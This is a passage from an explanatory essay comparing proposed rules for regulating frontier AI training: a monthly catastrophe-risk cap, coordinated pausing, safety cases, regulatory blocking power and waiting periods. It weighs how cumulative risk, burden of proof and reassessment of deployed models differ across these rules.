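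$$0.2 + \frac{1.0}{n} \le 1$$

or when training takes at least 1.25 months. The cap slows a dangerous step but doesn't prevent it, and the permitted risks add up. A company that used its full allowance for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe ($1 - 0.99^{12}$). Five such companies would together have a 45 percent chance, if their risks were independent. A cap per company therefore says little about the total danger unless something also limits the number of companies or the time.

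### Doubt, proof and the models already in use

The rules differ most when the evidence is poor, which is the normal state of affairs with a new model.

| Rule | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear | Does anyone reassess A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Testers show that a model is dangerous | B goes ahead | Not on a schedule, but access to A is restricted if a similar model fails |
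| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI shows that the RL run is safe enough | The run should wait | Only if A has another RL run or needs a new review |
| Amodei's power to block | The regulator shows that the risk is unacceptable | B probably goes ahead | Yes, if regular reports are required |
| Waiting period | Nobody shows anything | Staff use B when the time is up, unless an agency extends it | No |
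| Pachocki's limits | Developers show that they have reached a milestone | Training stops at the limit | No |
| Monthly risk cap | Assessors estimate the company's risk | It depends on how much margin they allow | Yes, while A adds to the risk |

A developer that carries the burden of proof has a reason to pay for better tests, because it can't start B without them. If the burden is on the regulator, the developer may gain from tests that find nothing. But a strict burden on developers can stop harmless models for years if nobody knows how to prove they are safe. A rule-maker could avoid both problems by limiting the effect of an unclear result, for example to a three-month delay that the regulator can renew only by naming what it still needs to know.

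Assessors face the same choice under a risk cap. If they think B's monthly risk is between 0.3 and 3 percent, a 1 percent cap allows B at the lower figure and forbids it at the upper one, so the rule has to specify which figure to use.

Most of these alternatives pay less attention to existing systems than halting first does. Amodei's framework from June is an exception. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would require a risk report at least every six months and let an agency withdraw dangerous models. An existing system could become considerably more dangerous within six months, through better tools or new uses, so a major change to it should probably trigger a new report as well.

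The risk cap gives the company a more direct reason to repair A. Any risk the company removes from A leaves more of the monthly allowance for B, and withdrawing A altogether would shorten B's minimum training time from 1.25 months to one month. The cap would therefore reward the repairs that advocates of halting first want, without making B wait for all of them. But assessors would have to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point in A's monthly risk, and nobody yet knows how to measure that.
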